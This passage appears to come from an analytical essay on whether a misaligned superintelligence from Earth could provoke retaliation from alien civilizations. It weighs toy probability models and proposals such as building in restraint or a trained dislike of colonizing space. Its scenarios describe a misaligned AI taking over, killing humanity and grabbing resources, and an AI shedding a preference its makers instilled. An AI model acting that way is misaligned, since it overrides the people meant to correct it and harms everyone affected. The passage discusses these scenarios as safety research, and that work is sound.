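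Nobody knows these values, so the ones used here are only illustrative. Let q be 0.05, a₁ be 0.5, S₂ be 1, and h be 0.8 for both kinds of AI. If the misaligned AI has killed everyone, S₁ is zero and retaliation adds nothing to the cost of misalignment. (Strictly, the result is slightly negative, because only an aligned AI leaves anyone alive to be hurt, but that is hardly a point in favor of misalignment.)

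If humans survive with 30 percent of what they would otherwise have had (S₁ = 0.3), the result depends on a₂, the chance that an aligned AI provokes a response.

| a₂ | Expected loss to retaliation with a misaligned AI | Expected loss with an aligned AI | Added cost of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.008 | −0.002 |
| 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.0008 | +0.005 |

Misalignment adds to the danger only if humans with an obedient AI would be fairly restrained. The danger is the same with either AI when a₂ is 0.15. When h is the same for both, a misaligned AI adds to the danger only if it is more than three times as likely as an obedient one to provoke a response, because the people who survive it have less than a third as much to lose.

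Changing q makes the result larger or smaller but cannot change its sign. This matters because estimates of how common aliens are differ enormously. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks humans are probably alone in the part of the universe they can affect. Naudé cites an estimate of about 36 communicating civilizations in the Milky Way alone. Doubling q doubles the added cost, but the added cost is still negative if humans plan to take every galaxy they can.

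The values of h can change the sign of the result. James_Miller and avturchin expect that by the time distant aliens could respond to a message from Earth, humanity will almost certainly have a superintelligence far better able to defend it. That helps only if the superintelligence would use that ability to protect people. If an aligned AI halved the damage, so that h₂ was 0.4, misalignment would add 0.002 even when a₂ was 0.2. But watchers who punish the guilty might target humans who ordered the expansion and spare those who had lost control of their AI, in which case misalignment would add less.

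Even the positive figure is small compared with the loss the AI causes directly. Humans who keep 0.3 have already lost 0.7, and an extra 0.005 is less than 1 percent of that. More pessimism about the watchers makes little difference, because a₁ and h₁ can't exceed 1, so the added loss can't exceed qS₁. With q at 0.05, that is larger than the direct loss of 1 − S₁ only if S₁ is above 0.95. Retaliation could account for most of the loss from misalignment only if the AI took over and left humans with more than 95 percent of what they would otherwise have had.

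The example also assumes that humans survive, which raises the estimate. If there is only a one in four chance that they do, the average value of S₁ is 0.075, and the risk adds 0.0007 instead of 0.005. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* proposes that an AI that expected to meet aliens might keep its makers alive for that reason. This would expose them to retaliation, but they would gain far more from surviving than they would lose to that risk.

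### A strike before the AI gets away

Watchers close enough to strike before any probes leave might respond to the project that builds the AI. The strike would then come while humans still had everything to lose, and the developers' work would have provoked it.

Vinding (2024), in *From AI to distant probes*, imagines AI-driven probes from Earth studying life around other stars, then supposes that someone else's probes are studying Earth. Such probes would focus particularly on civilizations approaching their own level of technology. If so, they would study humanity most closely just as AI developers were about to succeed.

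Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that nearby watchers exist who will strike at some threshold, and a 50 percent chance that a reckless project crosses it. If the strike destroys 80 percent of what humans have, the expected loss is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.004

This is almost as large as the 0.005 in the previous example, although the watchers are only a fifth as likely to exist. If a careful project would have a 30 percent chance of crossing the threshold, recklessness accounts for 0.0016 of the loss. If the watchers can't tell careful projects from reckless ones, recklessness accounts for none of it, and the risk is a reason not to build a superintelligence at all.

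These figures leave out what the project might do to humanity if nobody interfered. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise goes well. Left alone, humans would keep 0.7 on average. A violent strike would leave them with 0.2. If the watchers quietly disabled the machine, humans would keep 1, assuming they lost nothing by going without it. When violent and gentle interventions are equally likely, humans keep 0.6 on average, only 0.1 less than if nobody interfered. If the chance of a gentle intervention is above 62.5 percent, humans are better off with the watchers than without them.

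If the watchers deliberately waited until the last moment, they must have been confident of their control, so their intervention would probably be gentle. The optimistic version of the backstop argument may therefore be true of the same watchers who make an early strike possible.

### Worse for humans, better for others

Distant watchers are less likely to rescue humanity, but they could still save others from the AI. An impartial person counts the worlds such watchers might save as well as the harm they might do to Earth, while someone who cares only about humans counts only the harm.

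Suppose that 20 inhabited worlds, each as valuable as Earth, lie in the path of a misaligned AI, and that any response stops the AI in time to save all 20. With q still at 0.05 and a₁ at 0.5, the watchers save half a world on average. The retaliation that comes with their response harms the surviving humans by the equivalent of 0.006 of a world, about 80 times less. Even if the response saved only two of the 20 worlds, the benefit would be about eight times the harm. So an impartial person should hope that the watchers exist, even though a purely self-interested person might hope that they don't.

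Uninhabited space matters too, because somebody will eventually use it. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* gives its author's personal odds for how good the future would be under different rulers. They add up to about a 46 percent chance of a "pretty good" or better future under aliens with superintelligent AI, and close to zero under a misaligned AI. On those odds, there is some value in every galaxy the watchers keep from the AI. But the odds also include about a 5 percent chance of a mild dystopia under the aliens, which the misaligned AI almost never produces, so someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering may see less benefit.

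An impartial person may also value humanity's expansion less if other civilizations would use the galaxies anyway. According to *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, most of what humans gained by expanding would then be someone else's loss. This makes losing humanity's distant future less bad, but killing the eight billion people alive now would be just as bad.

The moral and prudential reasons for caution are also strongest in different circumstances. James_Miller and avturchin write that if life is common but superintelligence is rare, humanity is gambling with every living world in its region, and releasing a misaligned AI could be a moral catastrophe trillions of times worse than anything humans have done. But in that case, hardly anyone could retaliate. Where strong watchers are common, the danger to Earth is higher, but the moral stakes are lower because the watchers might protect their weaker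 neighbors. Fear of retaliation therefore can't replace concern for aliens, since it gives humans the least reason to be careful when the aliens are defenceless.

*Cosmic AI safety*, a 2024 essay by Vinding, argues that the actions that maximize humanity's chance of survival may overlap with those that create the best outcome for everyone, but that a perfect match would be extremely surprising. AI safety work that focuses only on human survival will probably neglect what an AI does to others.

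### Building in restraint

Both ways of counting favor AIs that are content with less. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled*, a 2024 list of neglected problems, calls an agent "fussy" if its preferences are hard to satisfy, and suggests making AI from Earth less fussy. For example, researchers could measure how risk-averse current models are and test whether fine-tuning makes them more cautious in situations they were not trained on. The list describes such measures as simple and unlikely to work, but worth trying in case some do. It predicts little resistance, because people generally like the idea of risk-averse AIs.

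Some forms of restraint conflict with others. An AI that cares only about its immediate surroundings will rarely mind what distant civilizations do with their own stars, but they will find it harder to trade with because they have little to offer it. An AI that cares about what happens everywhere is easier to bargain with but has more reasons to interfere.

The list describes this work as most important if humans lose control, since an obedient AI presumably just acts on human preferences. In the formula, this work lowers a₁. Cutting a₁ from 0.5 to 0.3 would reduce the expected loss with a misaligned AI by 0.0024. If humans became more restrained, cutting a₂ from 0.2 to 0.02, the expected loss with an aligned AI would fall by 0.0072, three times as much, because humans would have more to protect. With these numbers, human restraint prevents more harm unless the chance of misalignment is above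 75 percent. Human restraint also raises the amount the risk adds to the cost of misalignment, but only because it makes the outcome with an aligned AI safer.

Maxime Riché's 2025 forum series, which begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, makes the more specific suggestion of giving early AI systems an active preference against colonizing space. Developers could remove this preference later if the systems proved corrigible, meaning that they let humans correct them. The proposal is part of what Riché calls "Plan B" AI safety, which tries to limit the damage if alignment fails.

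Riché's reasoning does not involve fear of retaliation. In a later part of the series, he estimates that if humanity never settled space, other civilizations would recover at least 84 percent of the resources it could have claimed. If they would also use those resources about as well as humans, then a misaligned AI that spreads through space takes them from civilizations that might have done some good with them. An impartial person should then worry less about whether humanity ever settles space and more about what kind of AI settles it.

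The proposal would also remove the main reason most watchers have to attack. But it requires one preference to survive in an AI whose training has otherwise failed, and an AI that wanted more resources would have a strong incentive to drop that preference. Confinement could also be bad for people on Earth. An AI that can't use other planets may want more of Earth, which would lower S₁. All its machines would be close to people, so anyone who objected to its mere existence would have to attack it there. The case for the proposal is therefore stronger for the sake of aliens than of humans.

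Bostrom mentions the most extreme case of restraint, a superintelligence so aligned with the cosmic host that it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. Such an AI could do the host very little harm. But people who depended on it for medicine or defence would be in danger if it reached that conclusion, or if somebody tricked it into doing so.

### The case for going faster

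Naudé draws nearly the opposite lesson from the danger of aliens. He argues that humans may need AI to detect hostile civilizations and defend against them. Speeding up AI development might then be a wise precaution, and holding it back might eventually prove fatal, because artificial general intelligence would give humanity at least a small chance of surviving an attack by an alien AI. He also wants economic growth to continue until humans can afford to expand into the galaxy, and compares failure to the collapse of Easter Island after its people could no longer build ocean-going canoes.

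Part of his case rests on a simple game. Earth can broadcast its existence or stay silent. If it broadcasts, a nearby civilization can reply, ignore the message, or strike. A strike gives Earth a payoff of -1 and the aliens a positive payoff, because it removes a possible future attacker. Every other outcome gives both sides zero. The aliens therefore always strike if Earth broadcasts, so Earth should stay silent.

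This result follows from the payoffs because the game leaves out failed attacks, vengeful survivors and witnesses. Korhonen's attackers faced an 18.5 percent chance of punishment, so striking would be worthwhile only if the benefit exceeded 18.5 percent of the loss from punishment. Naudé concedes that the argument may be too human, and that superintelligences might prefer to cooperate or avoid one another.

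Naudé's conclusion about speed also depends on when the aliens would arrive. He cites an estimate that humanity should meet an expanding civilization in about 500 million years. If the danger is spread evenly over that period, delaying AI by 50 years adds a one in 10 million chance of meeting the aliens unprepared. If rushing raises the chance of a catastrophic misaligned AI by even one percentage point, it adds 100,000 times as much risk as it removes. Aliens already watching from nearby may be millions of years ahead, so gaining a few decades would hardly narrow the gap, and building the AI might be what provokes them. Naudé has a reasonable argument for building AI eventually, but not for hurrying.

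*Game theory effect of potential alien civilizations on AI* describes a trade-off between the risk of misalignment and the risk of falling behind in defensive technology. It notes that countries already treat AI as a defence priority. A few months' lead might matter between countries, but it almost certainly doesn't between civilizations whose ages differ by millions of years.

Naudé's advice is also hard to carry out in full. He recommends becoming an AI-led civilization able to expand into the galaxy, but he also endorses radio silence and the advice of Baum and colleagues to avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization. Humans could perhaps develop powerful defences and stay at home, but they could not fill the galaxy without somebody noticing.

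JordanStone warns that independent colonies multiply the risk of a galaxy-wide disaster, but also gives another reason to expand. If aliens exist, staying small doesn't keep the number of dangerous powers low, because others may spread anyway. A small, cautious civilization might also have no influence over how the others manage those dangers. JordanStone calls this one of the most uncomfortable implications of the argument.

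How much influence a civilization would gain by expanding depends on how a cosmic order weighs its members' wishes. Bostrom lists several ways it might do this, such as giving each civilization one vote, giving one vote for every joule of energy a civilization controls, or giving extra votes to those that arrived earlier. Taking more stars would add votes under the energy rule but not under equal votes. Bostrom warns against choosing whichever rule suits us and insisting on it. Taking stars before knowing the rule could also lead the others to treat humanity as a danger they need to manage.

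Bostrom's remarks on timing give only limited support for speed. He suggests only that the host may dislike delays that might become permanent. The passage of time itself seems relatively unimportant to him, and he finds it very unclear whether the host would like a later AI more than an earlier one.

Bostrom compares two six-month pauses to show why the type of delay matters. In one, a developer a year ahead of its competitors stops to double-check its safety mechanisms. This pause will probably end because the competitors are catching up. In the other, world leaders ban everyone from running advanced AI models. Bostrom thinks this pause is more likely to become permanent, since attitudes may harden and the agencies enforcing the ban may grow stronger. A host that agreed could accept a careful delay, particularly one that helped humans solve alignment.

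This doesn't imply that the host would punish a longer delay. Much of it may be too far away to punish anyone, and watchers who object to any superintelligence would welcome a permanent ban. Humans can't satisfy both the host and those watchers, and haven't heard from either, so what distant powers might want is a poor reason to change the schedule for building superintelligence.

### Small probabilities and unknown ones

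A common objection is that tiny chances of enormous harms should not guide policy, because otherwise anyone could justify almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster.

This is less of a problem for the prudential argument than it may seem, because humans can't lose more than they have. If the chance of capable objectors were one in a million, the expected deaths from retaliation would be at most 8,000 of the eight billion people on Earth. That limit would hold however many alien fleets or threatened galaxies were involved. A 1 percent chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone corresponds to 80 million expected deaths, so a policymaker could safely ignore the risk of retaliation and work on alignment.

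The impartial argument has no such limit. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a trillion worlds counts for as much as saving one world for certain, and anyone can make the imagined number larger. In *Cosmic AI safety*, Vinding admits that he too feels the topic is too speculative. He replies that humans might affect other civilizations in several ways, and that the chance that at least one of them is real doesn't seem extremely low. For example, he thinks it fairly likely that advanced life will become more common as the universe ages. This is a good answer to someone who thinks humans will never affect anyone else, but it doesn't show that anyone will attack Earth, which is a much narrower claim.

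A long chain of assumptions can also make a small probability look larger than it is. *What can we say about the cosmic host?*, a 2026 critique of Bostrom's draft, identifies five assumptions that his advice depends on. Advanced civilizations must be rational in some recognizable way, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the wider universe. Those preferences must give humans a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption has a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 17 percent. Retaliation requires fewer of them, because one frightened civilization could attack without coordinating with others or having a rule that anyone could discover.

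The more serious difficulty is that nobody knows whether the effects are good or bad overall. In the discussion of *Cosmic AI safety*, one reader doubted that humans would ever have strong enough evidence to tell whether their influence on other civilizations makes the future better or worse. Vinding answered that it would be a striking coincidence if the considerations balanced exactly, and that more research might help. The reply was that someone who is uncertain can use a range of probabilities rather than settling on 50 percent.

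In the worked example, a range may be more honest than a single number. If a₂ could be anything from 0.02 to 0.2, the risk adds somewhere between +0.005 and −0.002 to the cost of misalignment. An average would give a small positive number, but that number would mostly reflect the averaging method. More research on alien motives might narrow the range, though it is probably easier to find out what humans would do with an obedient AI.

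Some precautions are worthwhile whether or not aliens would retaliate. An AI with modest goals is less dangerous to people on Earth if alignment fails, even if the rest of the universe is empty. The value of broadcasting a warning to Andromeda depends much more on aliens existing, or at least on the AI taking that possibility seriously, and other uses of the money have far more certain benefits. One critic of James_Miller and avturchin's proposal pointed out that the same resources could save the life of someone in sub-Saharan Africa.
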